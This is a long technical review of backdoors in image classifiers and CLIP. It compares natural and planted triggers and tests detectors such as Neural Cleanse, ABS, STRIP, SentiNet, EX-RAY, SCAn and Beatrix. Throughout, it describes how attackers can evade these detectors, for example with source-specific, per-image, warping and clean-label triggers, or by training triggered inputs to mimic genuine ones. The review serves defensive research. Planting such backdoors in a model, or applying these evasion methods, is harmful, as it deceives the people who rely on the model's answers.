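Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors, far more than three existing scanners found: 24 for Neural Cleanse, 53 for ABS and 65 for DualTanh. These scanners found only patches, whereas the 315 also include patterns that filter or tint the whole picture or replace half of it. Replacing half the picture worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising when so much of the picture changes. The gap between 315 and 65 therefore reflects the range of patterns searched for as well as the quality of the search.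 The smaller numbers matter more to a defender using one of the older scanners, because each of those patterns could have led the scanner to flag a clean model as backdoored.

Such patterns do not have to look like noise. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues used an image generator to compute realistic flowers. Untampered networks assigned more than 95% of ImageNet pictures to a chosen class when one of these flowers was added, even in a corner.

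STRIP, the blending test, missed computed patterns more often than planted ones. Tao and colleagues ran it on pictures stamped with natural patch patterns, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean pictures. It missed fewer than 20% of the stamped pictures on only three of 20 ImageNet networks, whereas it had missed almost none of the planted triggers in its original experiments. Tao and colleagues explain that natural backdoors use features the network learned from ordinary pictures, so blending mixes them with the same kind of features from the other picture.

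Another possible explanation is how the two kinds of pattern arise. Training on false labels keeps strengthening a planted trigger after it already works, while a search with a size penalty removes whatever the computed pattern doesn't need to work. A computed pattern may therefore be just strong enough to work when pasted solidly, but too weak when blending fades it. Fading both kinds of pattern by the same steps and recording where each stops working would test this.

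### Where the patterns come from

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on networks with different designs trained on the same images. Most of the patterns worked on more than 70% of the test images. A universal pattern that changed the whole image's style did worse, working on around half the images for three of the networks.

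The networks' design and training procedure mattered less. Patterns computed from two networks of one family, such as ResNet, tended to work better within that family than outside it. Retraining a ResNet-18 with smaller batches lowered the success rates by about 20 points, but the patterns still worked around half the time or more. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks learn the same low-level, accidental features from the dataset.

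These experiments show that the patterns are not specific to one network. They are weaker evidence that the dataset is responsible, because every network compared was convolutional and trained on CIFAR-10, so something common to convolutional networks could produce the same result. Training one architecture on several datasets that share a target class would distinguish between the two explanations.

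Model hardening can also partly remove natural backdoors. The defender repeatedly computes new patterns, stamps them on training pictures and retrains the network to give the correct answer anyway. For one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the success rate of patch patterns from 95.0% to 26.9% and reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 93.1% to 91.0%. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses small changes to the whole picture, suppressed patch patterns only with a larger loss of accuracy. Mild versions left patch patterns that worked more than 70% of the time. After the strongest version, a pattern had to exceed the size limit to work, but the network classified only 56.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.8% for a normal one.

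In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues found that planted backdoors were easier to remove than the natural patterns in clean models. They retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models with the same budget, then measured how large a pattern had to be to work afterwards. The average size rose from 25.8 to 60.2 pixels in the clean models and from 19 to 97 in the backdoored ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for the backdoored models. We would expect this if a natural pattern shares features with the pictures the network has to classify, while a planted trigger can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

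### The birthday cakes in CC3M

A search in an unpoisoned model sometimes leads back to an oddity in its training data. In their study of poisoned CLIP models, Huang and colleagues used CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. They ranked the pictures by how isolated each one's representation was from its neighbours, then looked at the top of the list by hand. Some were placeholders for images that had disappeared from the web. Others had similar content and an identical caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

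There were 798 of these, about 0.03% of the data. This was more than three times as many pictures as had to be relabelled to plant a patch trigger in the same collection, so Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes had created a backdoor by accident. To check, they adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP by searching for a mask and a pattern that bring the stamped picture's representation close to that of the cake caption, instead of raising the score of a class.

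The reconstructed pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images in their own model. A pattern reconstructed from a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset, worked on 98.92%. ImageNet has no birthday-cake class, so that caption was presumably added to the usual thousand class captions.

Huang and colleagues anticipated the objection that such a search might succeed for any caption, so they repeated it with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Two runs produced patterns that worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of the images. But the cake search started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the shark searches started from random values. The starting point probably matters a good deal, because the two shark runs had the same target and settings, yet one pattern worked on more than three times as many images as the other. A fairer comparison would start the shark search from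 a photograph of a shark.

The cake search also started with a mask that covered the entire picture, then gradually reduced it over 250 steps. Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the picture the final masks covered. If a mask still covered most of the picture, a high success rate would be unremarkable.

The experiment tested the reconstructed patterns, not the original photographs, so it doesn't establish that a cake cut out of one of the 798 pictures would transfer. Pasting such a cut-out onto ImageNet pictures, with noise in the same area as a control, would settle that. Retraining without the 798 pictures would show whether they are the cause, at least in the CC3M model.

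### A pattern that separates two birds

Liu and colleagues give a weaker example that looks similar. They placed a computed 25 × 25 pixel pattern in the top-left corner of hummingbird pictures, and a clean ImageNet network classified 78% of them as juncos, which are small songbirds. When enlarged, the pattern resembles a junco's eyes and beak.

The host images were all hummingbirds. A picture of one small bird already contains much of the evidence for another, so the pattern had to supply only the missing evidence. Tao and colleagues' VGG16 pattern had to override the evidence in images from every ImageNet class, which is much closer to what a universal trigger does.

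Scanners that check pairs of classes nevertheless report such patterns as backdoors. Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to filter out these false alarms. When a scanner finds a pattern that makes the model classify pictures of a victim class V as a target class T, EX-RAY checks whether the pattern merely reproduces the features that distinguish V from T.

EX-RAY works on the feature maps in a late layer of the network. Let g be the part of the network up to that layer and h the rest. For a picture x_V of the victim class and a picture x_T of the target class, EX-RAY looks for a list M with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, such that

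h(M·g(x_T) + (1 − M)·g(x_V)) = T

h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V

A value of 1 in M replaces that feature map with the one from the other picture, 0 leaves it unchanged, and values in between mix the two. The first line requires that copying the chosen features from the target picture into the victim picture changes the answer to T. The second requires that copying them from the victim picture into the target picture changes the answer to V. An optimiser finds the M with the smallest total that satisfies both lines across many pairs of pictures.

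The exchange has to work in both directions because a pattern can succeed by suppressing the victim class's features instead of adding the target's. A one-way search can miss the suppressed features.

EX-RAY computes one list, M₁, from clean pictures of the two classes. It computes another, M₂, from victim pictures with and without the pattern. It then classifies the pattern as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

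where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. The left side measures how much the lists overlap, and the right side is a fraction of the smaller list. Here is an invented example with five feature maps:

| List | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, between the two classes | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| M₂, for a beak-like pattern | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
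| M₂, for a planted square | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.0 |

The beak-like pattern overlaps with M₁ by 1.8, or 90% of the smaller total, while the planted square overlaps by 0.1, or 5%. With β at 0.8, EX-RAY would dismiss the beak-like pattern as a false alarm but still flag the square.

The optimiser doesn't always find the same features, so EX-RAY also has a functional check. It uses M₁ to swap features between victim pictures with and without the pattern, and M₂ to swap them between the two classes. If the model's predictions change as intended more than 80% of the time in all four swaps, EX-RAY classifies the pattern as natural even when the lists overlap little. A model passes as clean if all its reconstructed patterns count as natural.

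### What fewer false alarms cost

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the patterns that ABS had found in the TrojAI models. The table covers models with planted polygons, along with a small set of ImageNet models with planted patches.

| Models | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | Caught, with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Flagged, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 19 of 552 |
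| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 46 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 53 of 504 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

In round 2, EX-RAY removed 91% of the false alarms but also dismissed some planted triggers, which raised the number of missed backdoors from 22 to 78. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. If 100 of 10,000 models had one and the round 2 rates applied, ABS alone would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 3,900 clean models, while ABS with EX-RAY would catch 72 and wrongly flag about 340. The share of flagged models that had a backdoor would rise from about 2% to 17%. A defender who can inspect every flagged model by hand might still prefer ABS alone.

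Checking the exchange in both directions was worth the extra work. In round 2, it caught 198 backdoored models, while a version that checked only the exchange from target to victim caught 157. Both versions raised 19 false alarms.

Neural Cleanse needed the filter even more. In a comparison on round 2 models, it flagged 180 of 252 backdoored models (71%) and 332 of 552 clean ones (60%), so an alarm was very weak evidence of a backdoor. EX-RAY reduced the flagged models to 127 backdoored and 73 clean.

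Liu and colleagues describe one false alarm that EX-RAY failed to remove and one real backdoor that it missed. The false alarm came from a clean model in which two traffic signs were so alike that an arbitrary small disturbance could turn one into the other. The pattern ABS found didn't resemble either sign's distinguishing features, so EX-RAY kept the alarm. In the backdoored model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders. The attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, and EX-RAY classified it as a natural feature.

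The second failure suggests that an attacker could easily evade the method by choosing a trigger that looks like part of the target class. Liu and colleagues tested a more elaborate attack, in which the attacker trains the network to represent triggered pictures much like genuine pictures of the target class. In a strong version of this attack, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, and EX-RAY could catch the backdoored model only by also flagging 13 of 20 clean models. The attack also reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a careful customer might notice.

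EX-RAY therefore tests both whether a pattern transfers and whether something other than a backdoor could explain its effect. TRACE's comparison with reference pictures also tests for such an explanation.

### Optimised patches in the TrojAI models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, identifies the clean models that at least half of the detectors misjudged in each round, counting only each team's best detector. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The report calls them candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because being misjudged doesn't prove that a model contains a pattern that works like a trigger.

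The candidates had little in common from round to round. In some rounds, a disproportionate number had been trained on the same dataset. Candidates also tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models, even though, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. This training may suppress some patterns while making clean models harder to judge in other ways.

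Reese and colleagues then searched for patterns directly in the models of round 11, which classified traffic signs on street backgrounds. They optimised patches of three sizes for both clean and backdoored models, placed either in the top-right corner of the picture or on the sign. Each patch had to make the model misclassify pictures of one randomly chosen sign in a consistent way. They ran every attack five times from different random starts.

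Large patches in the corner usually worked, probably because the model treated them as the main sign. When the patches were only 16 pixels wide on a 256 × 256 image, the typical success rate fell below 20%. Small patches on the sign itself, covering 5% to 15% of it, did better, and they are the closest match to the planted polygons.

Success rates were broadly similar in clean and backdoored models at every patch size and position, except that some small patches on signs worked unusually well in backdoored models. Reese and colleagues examined the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time. When the chosen sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most of those also looked like it. Apart from patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the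 planted triggers almost always worked.

They also replaced the optimised pattern with black, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. In the corner, black and noise had no effect at any size. On the sign, small patches of noise or of the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%. Black patches sometimes did better, which is a reason to prefer noise as a control there. The optimised patches worked best throughout, so covering alone can't explain their success.

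Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, which they call "effectively a different class of attack". The VGG16 pattern, at 93.82%, shows that this is not true of every model. Several differences could explain the gap. Some round 11 models had strong adversarial training, and the patches had to work under simulated rain, fog and other image changes. Reese and colleagues also report the median of five attempts in their main comparison, while Tao and colleagues report the best CIFAR-10 figures over several target classes. How closely a computed pattern can match a planted one evidently depends on the model and on how thorough the search is.

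They also conclude that natural vulnerabilities don't seem to have distorted the competition's scores. Round 11 was a poor test of this, because only one of its 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the detectors. In round 3, which also used traffic signs, 11 of 144 were. Running the same patch attacks on those 11 models and the other 133 would show whether the misjudged models are easier to fool.

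## Triggers that do not transfer

A planted trigger can fail to transfer, and patterns that do transfer can also occur in clean networks. Early attacks used universal triggers, and most detectors are designed on the assumption that triggers are universal, but a backdoor does not need a universal trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe a backdoor as a second task that the attacker teaches the network alongside its normal one. A yes-or-no rule, Bd(x), determines which task the network performs on picture x. In the simplest attack, Bd(x) is 1 whenever the picture contains a certain square. The rule can also depend on what else the picture shows. The trigger can be a change to the whole picture, such as a new colouring, or something already in it, such as a car in a rare colour.

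The pasting test works only if the defender can locate the trigger, cut it out and flip the predictions on other images by pasting it in. More complicated trigger rules can make any of these steps fail.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source-specific trigger that makes a face-recognition system misidentify a crooked administrator as the chief executive. The system still identifies everyone else correctly, with or without the trigger.

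Networks don't readily learn to respond to a trigger on only one class of image. Tang and colleagues first put a trigger only on mislabelled pictures of one class of traffic sign. It worked on 99.6% of pictures of that class, but also on 54.6% of pictures across all classes, because the network hadn't been trained to ignore it elsewhere. They then added pictures of other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The trigger still worked on 96% to 98% of pictures of the source class, but caused errors on only 4.7% to 12.1% of other pictures. Triggers therefore seem to transfer broadly by default, unless an attacker trains the network to restrict them.

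At the lowest of those error rates, a pasting test with hosts drawn equally from all 42 eligible classes would give a transfer rate of only about 7%. The trigger flips nearly every host from the source class, but only one host in 42 comes from that class.

Tang and colleagues tested SentiNet on this attack and gave it the exact trigger, so it could not fail at locating the trigger or cutting it out. The only remaining test was whether the trigger flipped the model's predictions on other pictures. The table shows the share of clean pictures each detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of triggered ones.

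| Detector | Traffic signs, universal trigger | Traffic signs, source-specific trigger | CIFAR-10, universal trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, blending only with the source class | not applicable | 54.2% | not applicable | 11.3% |
| SCAn | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

Random flagging would give a false alarm rate of 95%, so SentiNet did only a little better than chance. SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues propose, tests whether the network's internal representations of each class form one group or two, without pasting anything. They estimate that it must process about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more.

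A defender could also compute a separate transfer rate for each class of host. The trigger should then stand out, with a rate of about 98% in one class. The third row of the table suggests that choosing the right hosts helps, although blending also damages the source-class features that the trigger needs. Pasting a small region would leave most of those features intact. But using ten hosts per class would require 420 hosts instead of 100. False alarms would also rise. Even in a clean network, the computed pattern that turned hummingbirds into juncos had a high success rate on one class.

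Source-specific triggers remain a problem for newer detectors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests its own detectors and existing ones on a similar attack that also adds correctly labelled pictures containing the trigger. The paper describes this attack as much harder to detect than conventional mislabelling.

### Where the additive model fails

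In the additive model, a trigger adds the same amount s to the target's score in every picture. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the hosts' leads average 7 with a standard deviation of 2 in every class. Flipping 98% of the source class then requires an s of about 11.1, while flipping only 4.7% of the other hosts requires about 3.7. No single value of s can do both, unless nearly every picture in the source class happens to have a smaller lead than nearly every other picture. The trigger's contribution has to depend on the host:

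s(x) = 3.7 + 7.4·C(x)

Here C(x) is 1 if the picture shows the source class and 0 otherwise. Most of the trigger's strength comes from its combination with the source class.

Like a source-specific trigger, a natural feature can depend on its context. A pair of ears, for example, can count for more on a cat's head than away from it. This dependence makes natural features fail the pasting test.

Tang and colleagues found a similar resemblance in the network's internal representations. In a two-dimensional plot, pictures with a universal trigger formed a group separate from genuine pictures of the target class, but pictures with a source-specific trigger were mixed in with the genuine ones. The plot does not show every difference, since SCAn could still tell the source-specific trigger pictures from the genuine ones.

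### A different trigger for every image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) used one network to generate a new trigger for each image and trained classifiers to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. They also tested images with triggers made for other images, to check that the triggers were not reusable.

| Dataset | Attack success with the picture's own trigger | Correct answers with another picture's trigger | Correct answers with no trigger |
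|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 95.25% | 99.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.32% | 88.16% | 94.65% |
| Traffic signs | 99.84% | 96.80% | 99.27% |

Even if every error in the CIFAR-10 row were a switch to the target class, the transfer rate would be only about 13%. This test used complete triggers, so even a defender who cut out the trigger perfectly would fail to change the predicted class of most images it was pasted onto. The trigger is also hard to locate. Grad-CAM's heat maps spread across the image instead of concentrating on the trigger. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the network having to compare the trigger with the rest of the image.

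Varying the trigger pattern from image to image is not enough to prevent transfer. When Nguyen and Tran removed the training penalty for reuse, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images carrying a trigger made for another image fell to about 10%, so a trigger made for one image worked on almost any other.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, got mixed results with a different method, which gives each picture its own trigger by hiding a short message in it as faint noise. On 200 classes from ImageNet, a picture's own trigger worked 99.5% of the time and another picture's trigger 23.3%. On a set of celebrity faces, the figures were 100% and 98.1%, so a trigger made for one face nearly always worked on another.

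Li and colleagues suggest that the face triggers transferred because faces have similar features. Similar features can't be enough, because Ma and colleagues repeated Nguyen and Tran's attack on another set of faces and found little transfer. The network still identified 82.5% of the faces correctly with mismatched triggers, compared with 89.8% with no trigger. The two experiments used different attacks and datasets, but their results suggest that transfer depends more on whether training penalises reusing a trigger on other images than on how similar the images are.

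Ma and colleagues also compared detectors on 4,000 pictures from each of two datasets, half of them with triggers. They scored the detectors by F1, where 100% is perfect.

| Detector | Traffic signs, universal | Traffic signs, image-specific | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SCAn | 91.4% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 33.0% |
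| Beatrix | 98.1% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

SentiNet, which Ma and colleagues had to rebuild from its published description, caught none of the images with image-specific triggers. SCAn also did much worse on these triggers than on universal ones, so a method that handles source-specific triggers may not handle image-specific ones. Beatrix kept its accuracy because it doesn't need the trigger to work on other images.

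An attacker can weaken Beatrix by training the network to give triggered pictures the same feature combinations as genuine ones. In a moderate version of this attack on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 83.3% of triggered pictures at a 5% false alarm rate. In a stronger version, it caught only 40.5%, but the network's accuracy on clean pictures fell to 69.5%, which a customer would probably notice.

### Two ordinary objects together

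A backdoor can also require two ordinary objects, such as an umbrella and a bicycle, to appear together. Neither object activates the backdoor alone, and the attacker may not need to edit the picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a text equivalent, in which the trigger is a certain combination of words in an otherwise normal sentence.

Cutting is the step most likely to fail here. If the defender cuts out only the umbrella, it can activate the backdoor only on host images that already contain a bicycle. If 2% of them do, the umbrella's transfer rate will be about 2% at most, even if the umbrella and bicycle together work every time. The defender has to cut out both objects and paste them together.

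PatchSearch can't capture both objects when they are far apart, because it cuts out a single window. SentiNet might, since its mask can have several separate parts. It usually found both toaster patches when a picture had two, but each of those patches worked independently. Ordinary objects are harder to capture together because they have their own classes, so SentiNet's subtraction step could remove one from the mask. SentiNet also tests the full mask, which might still contain both, but two whole objects can cover much of the host image. That lowers the network's confidence under noise and makes the region look harmless. These are expectations based on how the methods work, not measured detection rates.

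Chou and colleagues acknowledge that patches that work only with specific images, and patches in separate pieces, may be hard for SentiNet to detect. They say that catching non-universal patches may require a new approach to the final detection step, which assumes that a successful attack changes the predictions on images of different classes. They also doubt that anyone could make a universal patch whose effect depends on two of its regions together. An attacker who controls the training data has an easier task, because they can use the labels to teach the network the dependency directly, as Tang and colleagues did with the trigger and the source class.

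### Changes to the whole image

Some triggers have no region to cut out. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight warp, which moves the existing pixels without adding a pattern:

x'(i, j) = x(i + u(i, j), j + v(i, j))

The value at position (i, j) in the warped picture x' comes from a nearby point in the original picture x. The offsets u and v vary smoothly across the picture but are the same for every picture.

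| Dataset | Attack success with the chosen warp | Correct answers with other warps | Correct answers with no warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.86% | 98.20% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 93.55% | 94.15% |
| Traffic signs | 98.78% | 98.01% | 98.97% |
| Face attributes | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.99% |

A warping trigger is universal, since the same warp works on pictures of any class. But a piece cut from a warped photograph of a cat contains slightly displaced parts of the cat, and pasting it onto a car leaves the rest of the car unwarped. For the pasting test to work, the defender would have to apply the warp itself to the car, but the defender doesn't know the warp. A colour filter causes the same problem, because pasting a tinted fragment doesn't tint the rest of the image.

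People cannot reliably detect warping by eye. In a test, viewers mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for clean ones, compared with 8.7% of pictures with a patch trigger. Nguyen and Tran report that the automatic detectors they tried also failed to flag their networks.

Other whole-image triggers are easier to detect without pasting. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on an attack that adds a faint reflection, like that in a photo taken through glass. It detected 98.5% of the triggered pictures at a false alarm rate of 1%. STRIP had also detected every picture with a cartoon blended over it. A trigger that covers the whole image can therefore leave a clear trace in the network's behaviour, even though it has no separate patch to paste onto other images.

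### What a low transfer rate rules out

A low transfer rate is good evidence that the pasted region is not a universal trigger at the size and position tested. If none of 97 suitable hosts switches to the target class, the true transfer rate on similar hosts is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The region is then also very unlikely to be a universal adversarial patch. The picture it came from may still contain a trigger, because the cut-out may have missed part of the trigger, or the trigger may work only in another position, on another class, with another object or on that one picture.

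A negative result is more reassuring when more triggers are universal. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 pictures, the test missed one of the 100 triggers. That left one triggered picture among roughly 97,900 that passed, so passing reduced the probability of a trigger from 0.1% to about 0.001%. If 40 of the 100 triggers did not transfer and the test missed them all, about 41 triggered pictures would pass, and the probability would fall only to about 0.04%.

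Attackers who know that a defender relies on the pasting test have a reason to choose triggers that don't transfer, so the share of such triggers could be much higher than 40%.

A low rate is even weaker evidence about the model as a whole. A backdoored network should pass the pasting test on clean pictures, just as it passes an accuracy check, so even many negative results don't rule out a backdoor that nobody has activated yet.

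## Whether transfer can define a trigger

A trigger can be defined by its origin, as a pattern that somebody made the model respond to by poisoning its training data or editing its weights. It can also be defined by its behaviour, as any pattern that controls the model's answer across many images, whatever the model's history. A pasting test measures only behaviour, so a region that moves nearly every host image to one class may not be a trigger by origin.

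Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" for a weakness in a clean model, because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. But someone can also deliberately exploit a clean model after training. In their hypothetical example, a model learns from ordinary aerial photographs that a soccer field is strong evidence of a school, and someone who wants to disguise a military base builds a soccer field on it. The field works as a planted trigger would, even though nobody tampered with the model.

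Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by behaviour, regardless of whether anyone injected it, just as a software flaw is a vulnerability even if no programmer intended it. But their definition requires more than transfer. The model must be accurate on clean pictures, one transformation must send most of the victim's pictures to the target class, and people must still classify the altered pictures as they did before.

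A pasting test has no equivalent of that last condition. Tao and colleagues can't ask people about every pattern either, and they use a size limit that is only a rough substitute. Under that limit, they counted replacing half of a picture as a natural backdoor, although many viewers would no longer be sure what the picture showed.

### A backdoor made of hats

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They start from robust statistics, which usually tries to learn from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Its methods depend on knowing what the clean data look like. If clean data roughly follow a bell curve, for instance, corrupted points stand out, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

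To illustrate the problem, they built a backdoor from hats, which already occur in ImageNet. They rendered the hats with 3DB, a tool for generating test images, and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures. The labels stayed correct because the pictures still showed cats. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else shifted the model's predictions towards "cat". They give no success rate in the text, so we can't compare the hat's strength with that of an ordinary trigger.

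The hat is plainly a trigger if we define triggers by their origin. But another training set could contain exactly the same pictures and labels because some cat owners like to dress up their pets. Any procedure that examines only the data, or a network trained on them, must give the same result for both sets, so it will either miss the attack in the first or wrongly report one in the second. Similarly, the tennis ball acts like a trigger although nobody altered the data.

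This argument rules out only a detector that works without assumptions, and many assumptions are reasonable. If a hundred pictures of ships, lorries and frogs all have the same red square and the label "dog", an attack is by far the most likely explanation. Even the pasted hats might be detectable from their edges or lighting, though Khaddaj and colleagues note that more careful editing could make them look natural.

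They sort existing defences by what they assume. Some assume that poisoned pictures form a separate group in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger has a certain shape or size, that poisoned pictures don't help the network classify clean ones, or that the features a network needs appear in more training pictures than the attacker can alter. An attacker can avoid a defence by breaking its assumption. The pasting test assumes that the trigger is compact and works on most images, and that ordinary regions of clean images don't. The hat could be compact and work on most images, and the defender could still be wrong about how it got there.

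### The strongest feature in the data

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength by what happens when the training set contains more or fewer pictures with it.

The support of a feature φ is the set of training pictures that contain it. For a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10, the support is 500 pictures. The output function is

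g(k) = average margin on pictures with φ, for models trained on exactly k other pictures with φ

where the margin is the raw score of the picture's label minus the highest score of any other class. For a relabelled picture, the label is the attacker's, so a positive margin means that the backdoor works on it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more picture:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They expect a rare dog breed to be a strong feature, because one more picture of the breed noticeably improves the model's accuracy on it. Sky and grass should be weak, because one more picture with either changes very little.

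Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with equally large support. They compare strengths at k = αp, where p is the size of the support and α is the share of the training set that each model sees.

To estimate these quantities, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually training each network on a random half of the pictures. Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 GPUs. With the red square, the margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of poisoned pictures in the training half, while the margin on clean pictures stayed flat.

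From the trained networks, they estimated how much each training picture raises or lowers the margin on every other picture. Poisoned pictures should raise one another's margins, because each one strengthens the link between the trigger and the label. The detector looks for groups of pictures that do this unusually strongly. Finding the best group exactly is impractical, so the detector starts from a random group and keeps swapping pictures in and out while the group's total effect on its own margins rises. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 pictures to 5,120. Pictures that keep ending up in these groups get high scores.

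Khaddaj and colleagues then deleted the top-scoring 10% of the training set, or 20% for the attack in the second row of the table, and trained again. In the clean-label attacks with "altered pictures", the attacker added adversarial noise to the pictures before inserting the trigger.

| Attack | Poisoned share | AUROC of the scores | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
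| Relabelled | 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| Relabelled | 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| Relabelled | 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Relabelled | 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, altered pictures | 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, altered pictures | 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label | 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 3.4% |

The method removed every backdoor without looking for a patch or pasting anything. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because most of the pictures it deleted were often clean. With 1.5% of the pictures relabelled, only 750 were poisoned, so at least 85% of the 5,000 deleted pictures were clean. Because the method always deletes a fixed share, it would delete only clean pictures from unpoisoned data, but Khaddaj and colleagues report no such run.

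A rival method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on the first six attacks, leaving success rates below 1%. It assumes that training on poisoned pictures does not help the network classify clean ones. On the last two attacks, where the poisoned pictures were otherwise ordinary members of their class, it left success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%, which fits the view that a defence works only as far as its assumption holds.

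### Strong features that nobody planted

The good detection results don't establish that triggers are always the strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption by taking the true list of poisoned pictures and estimating how much those pictures raised the margin on each training picture. In seven of the eight attacks, this effect separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 97%, so poisoned pictures raised one another's margins more than those of clean pictures. But this check doesn't compare the trigger with any natural feature. The search is better evidence, because it could have returned a natural group and often returned the poisoned one. However, it was tested only on a ten-class dataset with one small type of network.

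In the remaining attack, the AUROC was only 60.9%, even though the trigger worked on 96.4% of pictures. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 pictures, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250. By then adding more made no difference, so the trigger's strength was essentially zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned pictures in each training set, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

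This failure follows from the definition. Adding up the gains gives

s(0) + s(1) + … + s(p − 1) = g(p) − g(0)

so a trigger that takes the margin from very low to very high must be strong at some value of k, but not necessarily at the one that the defender measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 poisoned pictures raise the margin from −5 to 7. The average gain is 0.024 per picture. If the whole rise happens within the first 100, the average gain is 0.12 up to that point and zero afterwards, and a defender who measures at k = 250 will find no strength at all.

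Strength is therefore a different property from transfer. It measures how fast the output changes as pictures are added, while the transfer rate depends on the level the output has reached. A feature can also be strong without transferring. A rare dog breed may be a strong feature, but the pictures used to measure its strength show the whole dog, so they don't test whether the dog's ear would override a picture of a car.

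Other clean content could rank highly. The 798 near-identical birthday cakes in CC3M, for example, would presumably support one another much as poisoned pictures do. Khaddaj and colleagues address such cases by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one.

That is a sensible answer for a defender who wants to remove the most exploitable feature, but it no longer distinguishes planted features from natural ones. It also assumes that a feature that is strong in training will work when added to other pictures, and the dog breed example suggests that this isn't always true. The attacker also already has the planted trigger, which will still work if the defender deletes the birthday cakes and leaves the red squares.

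### Whether origin matters to a defender

Tao and colleagues hold that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit both. How the model came to respond to a small pattern makes little difference to the victim once an attacker has one that works on more than 90% of images. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's answer to a particular image likewise needs to know how the model behaves, not how it came to behave that way.

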